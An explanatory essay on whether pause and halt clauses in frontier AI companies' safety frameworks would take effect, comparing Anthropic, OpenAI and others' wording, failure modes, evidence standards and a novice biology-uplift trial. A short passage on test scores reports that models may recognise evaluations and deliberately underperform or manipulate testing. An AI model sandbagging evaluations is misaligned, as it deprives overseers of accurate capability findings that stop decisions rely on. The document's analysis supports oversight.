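# Testing whether pause and halt clauses in frontier AI safety frameworks would work

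## What pause and halt clauses are, and the steps by which one would take effect

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for managing catastrophic risks from its most capable AI models, including AI-assisted biological weapons and AI systems that escape their developers' control. The earliest framework, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), puts the scale of such harm at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Nearly all frameworks contain a stop clause, a provision under which the company must withhold a model, restrict its use, pause training or halt development. Such a clause commits a company to give up something valuable based on its own findings, and nobody outside the company, and perhaps nobody inside it, can be sure beforehand that it would do so.

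### If, then, otherwise

Most frameworks rest on a conditional rule. If a model can do X, the company must have safeguards Y in place or stop. X is a capability threshold, which is a described level of dangerous ability. Y may include limits on access, measures against misuse, and security for the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief could use to run the model).

A 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer on "if-then commitments" gives an example. A model crosses the threshold if it can coach a malicious person with a college education, but no relevant expertise, to a substantial chance (perhaps more than 10 percent) of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot meet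 both conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it. In practice, the developer would probably have to pause development when warning signs appear, before the model has the full ability.

A stop depends on two findings. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, sets out the sequence in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The developer first asks whether the model has an ability that could enable extreme harm, and then whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. It stops only if the model has such an ability and the remaining risk is unacceptable. If its safeguards are ready in time, a company can cross one threshold after another without using its stop clause, so those crossings test only the safeguards.

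The idea became public in September 2023. Anthropic's policy took effect on the 19th, and a week later the nonprofit that had advised on it, then called ARC Evals and now METR, published the general proposal in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. METR asked for five components: limits on what a developer is prepared to handle, protections, evaluations that catch early warnings, a response that includes readiness to pause, and accountability. Part of the appeal was political, because the same document could win support from people who thought catastrophe was near and expected the rule to halt development, and from people who thought the danger was remote and expected the rule to impose little burden.

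METR did not expect voluntary promises to be enough. Because a careful company might stop while careless ones continued, it suggested an escape clause, a provision that lets a company relax its own requirements, usually when a competitor is proceeding without similar ones. A company using METR's version would have to tell its employees, board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

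In May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in France. They also undertook "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below the thresholds, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In the UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt and added that regulation would have to accompany it.

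Twelve companies had frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the frameworks and for halting development in eight, and only Cohere's had neither. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists several Seoul signatories, including Mistral, Inflection AI and Zhipu, as having published no framework.

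Some companies have since rewritten the texts those counts describe. By July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Meanwhile, California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework (Governor of California, 2025) and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. Nobody yet knows what would legally count as a violation, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*.

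### What a company can stop

The mildest stop is a delayed release, in which the company keeps a model it has built from customers. Restricting internal use is more disruptive, because AI companies use their own models for research and programming. Under METR's 2023 proposal, a developer that could not prevent misuse for bioweapons would have had to keep the model from its own staff too. Withdrawing a released model affects customers who already depend on it. The version of Anthropic's policy in force in 2025 provided for replacing such a model with a less capable one and, in the extreme case, deleting weights.

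Pausing a training run delays a company's next model without affecting its current products. The usual reason for a pause is inadequate security. A model that thieves could turn into a weapon is dangerous even before its release, because it could be stolen from the company's servers, so delaying the release doesn't reduce that risk. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, restricts deployment when its deployment safeguards fall short and pauses further capability development when its security does.

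Halting development is the broadest stop and the hardest to define. It might mean stopping work on one model, on every model above a certain size, or on the research that makes the next model better. Anthropic originally promised to pause "scaling", which it defined as increasing a model's capabilities through more computing power or better algorithms. Under that definition, stopping one training run would not have been enough if Anthropic's researchers kept improving the training method.

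### The six steps

A stop of any kind has to pass through the same chain.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who usually acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measure | A model, finished or partly trained | Test results and expert observations | Evaluation staff, sometimes outside testers |
| Judge | The results, the threshold, the state of the safeguards | A finding on whether the model is over the threshold and whether the safeguards suffice | Safety staff or an internal advisory group |
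| Order | The finding | A decision to stop, with a scope and a release condition | The chief executive or a delegate |
| Carry out | The decision | Halted jobs, locked weights, closed access | Engineers, security and product staff, cloud partners |
| Hold | A stop in force, plus requests for exceptions and news of rivals | A stop still in force | Executives, with the board watching |
| Release | Evidence on the release condition | Permission to resume, or a longer stop | Usually whoever gave the order |

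The release condition is what the company must show before the stopped activity may resume. The last column is a generalisation, and in places a guess, because many frameworks are vague about who acts. Stelling and colleagues found it unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. The Future of Life Institute could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment independently of the executives.

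Anthropic's 2023 policy spelled out more of these steps than most. The company would test a model every three months and after every fourfold rise in "effective compute", roughly the computing power that the same result would have needed without improved training methods. It aimed to set the tests to trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which real danger would begin. A model that fell just short of triggering them would be tested again at about two-thirds of the danger level, and its effective compute could then grow by another half before reaching that level. This margin holds only if ability rises fairly smoothly with compute and the danger level has been estimated correctly, and Anthropic acknowledged that evaluations of this kind were at an early stage.

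If a test triggered and the security for the next level was missing, training would pause at once, and the full judgement would follow during the pause. Judging and ordering thus changed places, which made delay the default while people argued. The analysis could end in one of three ways:

- The test had been too cautious. The company would build new tests and update the policy before training continued.
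- The model was close to the danger level. Training would stay paused until the company had defined the next safety level and put its security measures in place.
- The model was already past it. Staff would lock down the weights, and senior officers, including the chief executive and the head of information security, would meet at once to decide whether to delete them.

A separate provision dealt with a released model that proved more capable than tests had shown. Anthropic would stop supplying it to new customers and review existing uses for serious risks.

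### Four ways to fail

A pause or halt clause takes effect when its condition is met and the company orders the prescribed stop. Even when the condition is met, the stop may never be ordered. Suppose a company tests a model's biology skills in plain conversation and finds them below the threshold. A customer then connects the model to laboratory software, which raises its skills well above the threshold, and the company never finds out. The clause can also fail when testers correctly report that a model has crossed the threshold, if the chief executive decides that the risk is acceptable anyway.

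A clause can also fail in the opposite way, by triggering an unnecessary pause. For example, a model might score like an expert on a virology exam because the questions had leaked into its training data. The company might pause for three months, then discover that the model does no better than its predecessor on new questions. It would have lost that time, and everyone would have a reason to doubt the next alarm. METR had this worry from the start, and was not sure that anyone could build tests that reliably caught early warning signs without constantly raising false alarms.

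A stop holds if it stays in force until its release condition is met. Some stops are ordered but don't hold. For example, suppose a company pauses a training run until it has upgraded its security. In the fifth week, a rival launches a stronger model, and executives allow a short diagnostic run on the paused weights, then a longer one. By the ninth week, training is nearly complete but the security upgrade is not, even though nobody has lifted the pause. A stop also fails to hold if staff carry it out only in part, for instance by overlooking a copy on a partner's servers.

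The remaining failure happens outside the chain, when the company rewrites the clause before it can take effect. Suppose the threshold is meaningful help to a novice weapon-maker, and the company forecasts that its next model will reach it. The company changes the test to marginal risk, the risk its model adds to what other companies' models already impose. The new model then falls below the revised threshold, so there is no pause even though every later step works. *Silent Revision* (2026) documents the closest real parallel, in which Anthropic's original pause commitment became a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk".

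Revision alone doesn't prove that a policy has failed, since a badly placed threshold should be moved. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4, and the company warned at the outset that it was "building the airplane while flying it". A revision is worrying when it removes a pause or halt that the old wording would have triggered and the company has no new evidence that the danger is smaller.

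### Why the record settles so little

If a company has never ordered a stop, its pause clause may work but never have been triggered, or it may have failed when its condition was met. An outside observer can't tell which. Suppose there was a 5 percent chance that the condition would be met over some period. The probability of seeing no stop would then be 0.95 if the clause works and 1 if it doesn't. An observer who began by thinking these equally likely would now put the probability that the clause works at 0.475/0.975, or about 49 percent. The absence of a stop is therefore very weak evidence that the clause doesn't work.

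Real events provide limited evidence because each tests only part of the chain. The Future of Life Institute recounts that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release. That episode offers evidence about how a withdrawal works once ordered, but not about whether Anthropic's own staff would have made the measurements and judgments needed to order one. *The Law of Stop* (2026) draws on a more relevant case from August 2026, though it is a single case under one company's wording. OpenAI continued developing Astra although it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's highest cyber threshold.

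Waiting for a longer record is also a poor way to find out whether a stop clause works. Aviation and nuclear power improved their safety practices by learning from accidents, but Stelling and colleagues argue that some harms from frontier AI could be irreversible or global, which would remove the feedback that this learning depended on. The clause therefore has to be tested before the company needs it, by examining its wording and trying out its steps.

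Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed the company to document and test its procedures for pausing training and restricting access to models, and to manage its plans and finances so that it could support a pause if one proved necessary.

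## What the clauses now require, and how to test the wording

The easiest way to test a stop clause requires only the published text. Anyone can take a hypothetical situation and check what the clause would require the company to do. If the company's lawyer could defend carrying on, any stop would be voluntary. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a company can ignore a well-written rule. But outsiders can easily find flaws in the wording, even years before the clause matters.

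### Seven questions

A clause that binds a company has to answer seven questions.

- What triggers the stop? Staff can check for a described ability, such as coaching a novice to make a known pathogen. They can't check for "unacceptable risk" until somebody defines it.
- What standard of proof applies? Under a rule-out standard, the company treats a model as over the threshold unless it can show that the model is below. The alternative is to carry on until somebody proves that the model is over. When tests are weak, this choice can settle the outcome by itself.
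- Who decides? The text should name the office, and anyone who can overrule it.
- What exactly stops? A word as broad as "development" needs a definition.
- By when? Without a deadline, training can continue through weeks of deliberation.
- What ends the stop? Staff can verify that a listed security measure is in place. A stop that lasts until executives feel comfortable lasts as long as they like.
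- Which exceptions exist? These include any escape clause and the power to amend the text.

One way to test the wording is to give the same written case to several people who had no part in the drafting, and have each work out separately what the company must do. If they disagree, executives will be free to pick a reading. At least one reader should look for the most permissive interpretation the words allow, because a company under pressure will probably find it too. Agreement shows only that the clause is clear, and a clear clause, such as "We may pause if we wish", can still leave the company free to continue.

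### A detailed stop, from May 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, answered most of these questions. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). All of Anthropic's models had to meet ASL-2, and ASL-3 added stronger protections against misuse and theft of the weights. The stop applied when a model needed ASL-3 safeguards and Anthropic could not put them in place immediately.

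Anthropic had to make a positive case that a model was far enough below the threshold. If it couldn't, it would act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic acknowledged that it might do this for a substantial period with models that were not demonstrably close to the threshold.

Section 6.2 then set out what Anthropic would do in the meantime:

- The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the official in charge of the policy, could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance as ASL-3 but were quicker or simpler. Anthropic might block some of the model's answers, switch to a weaker model for one subject, or move the weights to an isolated network.
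- If no interim measure was adequate, Anthropic would replace the model with one below the threshold or, if the problem was security, delete the weights.
- Anthropic would not train another model of equal or greater capability until the ASL-3 security standard was in place. It would monitor models during pretraining, the long first phase of training, and pause any that caught up.

The pretraining rule is the best drafted of these. Anthropic defined "comparable or greater" as at least the same effective compute, so someone with the training records could check whether a pause was due. The release condition was nearly as concrete, requiring Anthropic to implement the security standard and establish that it was sufficient for the new model.

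The provision for interim measures was looser. Whether a quick fix gives "the same level of assurance" as the full standard is a matter of opinion, and the two officers who had to judge this also ran the company or reported to those who did. Under a footnote, they had to choose the adequate measure that changed the customer's experience least. Anthropic expected to need the harsher steps rarely, since interim protections would be available. It aimed to finish testing and reach a decision on capability within about a month, but it set no deadline for reducing the risk after that, beyond "promptly". It also promised to rehearse a training pause.

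Even this relatively strict clause depended partly on what rivals did, because Anthropic had warned since its first policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers were not keeping similar ones.

### Anthropic's policy in late 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* now centres on competitors. Version 3.4 (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Since the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. It will not promise to follow those recommendations on its own, arguing that a careful developer's pause could let careless ones set the pace.

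The promises to delay are in an appendix on competitors, which describes three scenarios.

| Scenario | What Anthropic needs evidence of | Must it delay? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic in the lead | It has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and no competitor soon will | Yes, until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
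| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has, or will soon have, such a model can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Yes, until its own risk reduction is at least as good as theirs |
| General upleveling | A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | No, but it must make a significant effort to match it |

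A single competitor with a comparable model and weak safeguards is enough to remove Anthropic's duty to delay, because Anthropic is then no longer in the lead and not all of its competitors have strong safeguards. Yet this may be the most dangerous situation, and it is the one in which racing is most tempting.

The term "highly capable" narrows the duty further. A model qualifies only if it crosses the threshold for automating AI research, which means that either it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of automation. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a steady or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. The policy has a separate threshold for models that can stand in for the rare specialists needed to design novel biological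 weapons, but crossing it triggers neither of the scenarios that require delay.

The burden of proof has also moved. In 2025, if Anthropic lacked evidence about its own model, it had to add safeguards or stop. Under the appendix, it must delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about other companies, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack this information and have to use its best judgement. If it is delaying because it is ahead and a competitor catches up, the obligation to delay ends, even if the risk has not been contained.

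Outside these scenarios, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to proceed. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. If marginal risk plays a major role in the argument for proceeding, the report needs explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a say in choosing the directors. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. This gives some indication of its intentions, but the company could consider a pause, reject it and still comply.

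In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research centre GovAI concluded that being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments that Anthropic would not follow in practice. It also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The argument for honesty is good if the old clause would have failed anyway, but nobody can now establish whether it would have. A weaker promise is also easier to keep, so Anthropic's compliance with the new text reveals less about how it would behave under pressure.

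### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI has kept much stronger language about halting. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds for each. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger, for example by giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. A model at the Critical level introduces a new kind of danger, for example because it could help an expert develop a novel pathogen comparable to the worst known ones.

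A High model needs security controls during development, and OpenAI may not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. In all three areas, OpenAI must "halt further development" at Critical until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

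The verb "specified" leaves room for dispute about when the halt ends. Read literally, the clause lets OpenAI resume once it has written down what adequate safeguards would be. But other passages require safeguards that reduce the risk during development, so a strict reader would say that OpenAI must also build them first. OpenAI doesn't define "further development", which could mean training the model that crossed the threshold, training its successors, or even running it for safety research. The instruction has no deadline, and it appears in a column headed "guidelines".

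The framework has no general rule-out standard. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders reviews the test results and makes a "holistic" judgement on whether a model has crossed a threshold. The group then recommends what to do, aiming to be as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk. The chief executive or a designee makes the decision and can do so without the group. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board may reverse them. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch concluded that the text was not much of a commitment, partly because the sections on safeguards generally didn't specify a required level of assurance.

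OpenAI's escape clause applies if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could then lower its own requirements in that area, but it would first have to rigorously confirm that this had happened. It would also have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when it appeared. The conditions have some value, especially the public acknowledgement, which would alert outsiders that the standard had dropped.

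OpenAI could also reach a similar result less visibly. When the advisory group assesses whether safeguards are sufficient, it must consider "the baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. If a rival's release has already raised that baseline, the group might accept weaker safeguards. OpenAI could then argue that it had nothing to acknowledge, because it would not formally have adjusted any requirement.

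OpenAI (2026) published its other text, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May to explain how it meets California's law and the European Union's code of practice. Under this framework, the company does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. The top tier for hacking ability closely follows the Critical threshold in the *Preparedness Framework*, but comes with no instruction to halt development. OpenAI reports that it has, out of caution, treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, but it gives this as an example of past practice and does not promise to do the same every time.

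California can fine a developer for violating its published framework, so it matters which document contains a promise. OpenAI names the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under the state's law, but the sentence about halting development is in the *Preparedness Framework*. To fine OpenAI for ignoring that sentence, the state would presumably have to argue that the two documents belong together. OpenAI says the two jointly set out its practices, which gives that argument some support.

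The halt sentence may not last, since OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By then it had paused some, but not all, of its work on Astra.

The three texts have different amendment rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, the board approves them after consulting the trust, and the company publishes the new version by the day it takes effect. Changes to the *Preparedness Framework* go through the advisory group to the chief executive or a delegate, who would also order any halt. For the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI presents material changes to two boards or their committees for oversight and has up to 30 days after an update to publish its reasons. Outsiders might therefore learn that a clause had changed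 only after OpenAI had relied on the new wording.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

In Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, reaching a threshold leads to a review. Under the September 2025 version, staff prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and the company releases the model externally only if a corporate governance body finds the case adequate. The company extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. The framework clearly requires approval before release, but it is much vaguer about training. The original text, from May 2024, was plainer. It said that if a model reached the warning threshold before safeguards were ready, the company would put deployment or development on hold, or take other steps such as designing more precise tests. In February 2025 the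 company added that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

Meta's framework of February 2025 required the company to stop developing a model at the critical level if it could not reduce the risk, but a model reached that level only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes Meta had listed. Because of the word "uniquely", Meta's model could fall below the threshold if a rival's model already made the same catastrophe possible, and Meta would not have to invoke an exception. Google DeepMind and Meta had both weakened or voided pledges to pause by July 2026, so even these texts may overstate what the two companies are now bound to do.

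xAI offered unusually exact numbers in August 2025. As a condition of deployment, its models had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, and had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts what it believes. Anyone with the test materials can check such a rule. But these numbers describe how a model behaves in a test, and a model that refuses 96 percent of dangerous requests may still be very dangerous to anyone who can get around the refusals.

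In its February 2025 framework, Microsoft committed to pausing both development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate, until its methods improved enough to do so. The clause is broad, but its application depends on how "sufficiently" is interpreted. Amazon committed the same month not to deploy models that exceed its thresholds without appropriate safeguards, which leaves a similar amount to judgement.

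### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues' December 2025 study is the most detailed comparison of these texts. They graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, which they based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies risks, analyses and evaluates them, treats them, and governs the whole process.

Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score only 52 percent if it adopted the best practice found in any of the frameworks for each criterion. So companies could improve a great deal by copying one another, but they would still miss roughly half of what the criteria demand.

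Nearly all the companies lacked specific capability thresholds for pausing development. This is compatible with METR's finding, from the same month, that eight of the twelve frameworks had conditions for halting development. METR recorded whether a company had stated any conditions, while Stelling and colleagues asked whether it had specified the level of capability at which it would pause. A sentence such as Microsoft's can meet METR's criterion without meeting theirs. Most companies also lacked a quantitative risk tolerance, meaning a stated probability of serious harm that they would not exceed. Without one, outsiders cannot check a company's finding that the remaining risk is "acceptable".

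The percentages measure the quality of whole documents, not the probability that a company would stop. A clause with excellent answers to six of the seven questions could also score 86 percent on the checklist, yet it would never take effect if the missing answer was the trigger. The study predates Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026, so Anthropic's score describes a text no longer in force.

### One case, three texts

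A hypothetical case shows how the clauses differ. On 1 March, a company finds that its new model can significantly help people with basic scientific training make known biological weapons. The model's weights are secure enough, but the filters that would stop users from getting this help won't be ready until 12 April, six weeks later. In February, a rival released a similar model with weak safeguards.

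Under the *Preparedness Framework*, this is a High model. OpenAI could not release it until the safeguards were sufficient, but it could continue training. The rival's release makes the escape clause available. OpenAI would have to remain more protective than the rival, which is not very demanding if the rival has done almost nothing. It would also have to judge that lower safeguards did not meaningfully increase the overall risk and announce the change. If it met these conditions, it could release the model before 12 April with partial filters.

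The *Frontier Governance Framework* makes no exception for what rivals do. OpenAI would have to hold back the model while the remaining risk exceeded acceptable levels. But the text gives no figure for what is acceptable, so OpenAI could decide that partial filters were enough. Training could continue in either case.

Anthropic's version 3.4 is the hardest of the three to apply. The model has not automated AI research, so it isn't "highly capable", and neither of the scenarios that require delay applies. A strict reader would conclude that Anthropic must still wait, because it plans to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones, which include filters of this kind. A permissive reader would reply that Anthropic may depart from the practices described in its Risk Report if it tracks and reports the departure, generally in the next report. Anthropic also promises to make a strong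 attempt to prevent changes that significantly increase risk, but only if they are "ongoing (as opposed to temporary)", and six weeks could well count as temporary. On the permissive reading, Anthropic would not have to wait, but it would have to give the public an explanation, and it would need approval from its board and trust if the rival's model played a major role in its reasoning.

The results change if the model can also do all of the company's AI research by itself. The *Preparedness Framework* would then require OpenAI to halt further development, at least until it had specified Critical-level safeguards. It is unclear whether the escape clause could lift the halt, because it lets OpenAI adjust "the level of safeguards" but doesn't mention halts. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI would still have to hold back an unacceptably risky model, but it would not be explicitly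 required to stop developing the model. Anthropic could proceed because the rival's safeguards are weak. If the rival and every other relevant competitor had strong safeguards, Anthropic would have to delay until its own were as good.

A real delay of the same length began on 30 November 2026, while version 3.4 was in force. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic had postponed the model to strengthen its protections against unauthorised hacking. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said that he might extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January. None of the capability thresholds in version 3.4 is about hacking. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay from the same month, Amodei (2026) described the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral, and rejected a general pause in AI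 development as infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic was thus willing to hold back a product without a clause that plainly required it to, which also meant that it could end the delay whenever it chose.

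## Deciding whether a threshold has been crossed when the evidence is ambiguous

A stop clause, however well worded, takes effect only when somebody finds that a model has crossed the threshold. No instrument directly measures a model's ability to do a scientist's job or help a terrorist build a weapon. Evaluators have to infer it from exam-style tests, small experiments and expert opinion, which often conflict.

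Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes how the company assessed whether the model had crossed a capability threshold. Its Frontier Red Team tested several versions of the model, saved at different points in training. Some had no safety training, so they wouldn't refuse dangerous requests. The team used the best score any version achieved and summarised its findings in a report. A separate team wrote a critique of the report, and both documents went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decided which safeguards the model needed.

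Taking the best score is a sensible precaution, because a thief or a determined user would also try to get the model's best performance. But it can't make up for a test that misses the danger altogether.

### Why test scores mislead

A model's score depends partly on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting its best performance, such as by giving it better instructions, more tools or several attempts. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step, although it thought it unlikely that the results were serious underestimates. For an earlier model, its teams had informally estimated a 30 percent chance that three more months of better elicitation would take the model past at least one of the warning tests for weapons.

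Tests also become too easy. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Until then, companies could cite tests on which models did worse than experts as evidence that the risk was low. That argument no longer works once models beat the experts, but a high score doesn't prove danger either, because most of these tests measure whether a model can answer questions about laboratory work. The threshold concerns whether a person with the model's help could do the work.

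A model may also recognise that it is being tested. If it then deliberately underperformed, a low score would not be evidence that it was below a threshold. Anthropic looked for signs that Opus 4.5 recognised tests and that it was holding back on tests of dangerous abilities. Anthropic acknowledges in its current policy that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

Even perfect measurements wouldn't settle some cases, because the thresholds are vague. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) compares its members' thresholds for biological weapons. All of them require the model's help to be "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and each company has to decide how much help that is. The companies also measured the help against different baselines. OpenAI used the tools available in 2021, Anthropic used the online resources of 2023, and Amazon used whatever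 else was publicly available. Suppose a new model triples a novice's chance of success compared with the tools of 2021, but is barely more useful than chatbots already on the market. It might cross OpenAI's threshold but not Amazon's. A baseline that moves with the market can also hide a steady rise in danger, since each new model adds only a little to the last.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends using many sources of evidence together to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, but concedes that nobody knows exactly which combination would show that it has.

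### What a flagged test is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much the standard of proof matters. Suppose a new model has a 10 percent chance of being over the threshold, and the company's test flags 80 percent of models over the threshold and 20 percent of models under it. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be over, and the test would flag 80 of them. It would also flag 180 of the 900 that were under. So only 80 of the 260 flagged models, or 31 percent, would be over the threshold.

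Suppose the test flags the company's model, and the chance that the model is over the threshold is now 31 percent. The company must stop under a rule-out standard with a 5 percent limit, but it carries on if the rule is to stop only when the model is more likely than not to be over. Two companies with different standards could therefore agree on every fact and make opposite decisions.

The choice of rule depends on how harmful each mistake is. Stopping makes sense when the probability *p* that the model is over the threshold, multiplied by the harm from missing a crossing, exceeds (1 − *p*) multiplied by the harm from an unnecessary stop. A limit of 5 percent is right if a missed crossing is 19 times as harmful as an unnecessary stop. A limit of 50 percent is right only if the two mistakes are equally harmful, which is hard to defend if the danger is a catastrophe and the stop lasts a few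 months. But across the 1,000 models, the 5 percent rule would cause 180 unnecessary stops and still miss 20 of the 100 crossings, while the 50 percent rule would stop no models and miss all 100.

The quality of the test matters as much as the rule.

| Test | Flags models over the threshold | Flags models under it | Chance of being over if flagged | Chance of being over if not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
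| Original example | 80% | 20% | 31% | 2.7% |
| Weak elicitation | 50% | 10% | 36% | 5.8% |
| Test too easy | 98% | 90% | 11% | 2.2% |

If elicitation is weak, the probability that a model has crossed the threshold stays above the 5 percent limit even when the test doesn't flag it. If the test is too easy, it flags nearly every model, so a flag barely raises that probability from the initial 10 percent. A strict rule-out standard would then stop almost every model, and the company would soon want a different test or a different rule.

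Further testing may not end a stop quickly. In the original example, a flag multiplies the odds that the model is over the threshold by four, and a clean result divides them by four. One flag followed by one clean result brings the probability back to 10 percent, still twice the 5 percent limit. The company would need a second clean result to get below the limit, and the tests would have to be independent. Two virology quizzes probably aren't independent, because whatever makes a model look safe on one is likely to do the same on the other.

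This example assumes figures that nobody knows for real tests. To measure how often a test catches dangerous models, a company would need models it already knew were dangerous. Decision-makers have to estimate these rates instead, usually without writing their estimates down.

### Claude Opus 4 and the trial that followed

Anthropic applied a rule-out standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger ASL-3 safeguards. A model would cross the threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had not determined that Claude Opus 4 crossed this threshold, but it later explained that the model's improving test results meant the company could no longer confidently rule it out.

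The company added classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous biological, chemical or nuclear information. It also used more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held the model's weights. It reserved the right to relax these protections if further testing showed that the model did not need them.

This is good evidence that a company can act on an ambiguous finding. But the finding caused relatively little disruption, because Anthropic had prepared the safeguards in advance and could release the model on schedule. If the safeguards had been six months from completion, the same finding would have required Anthropic to hold the model back, and the people judging the evidence would have known that.

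That summer, a trial tested whether models of this generation gave novices much help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers.

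Over eight weeks, the participants worked on tasks resembling the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions on how to do the work. The main measure was whether they completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from.

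Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the other group, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

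The result was reassuring but weak evidence. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but far fewer people succeeded. They later calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting it. Someone might start out thinking it equally likely that AI doubled the odds and that it made no difference. A trial like this would find no significant effect about 64 percent of the time in the first case and at least 95 percent of the time in the second, so a nonsignificant result alone should lower that person's probability of a doubling from 50 percent to about 40 percent. The slightly lower success rate in the AI group should lower it a little more, but not close to 5 percent.

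The trial also measured something different from Anthropic's threshold, which concerned attackers with funding and up to a year to work. Participants had eight weeks, and many didn't get the most from the models. For example, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work for the model to examine. Those differences could make the trial understate the danger. But the researchers also supplied the materials and simplified some tasks, which a real attacker couldn't count on.

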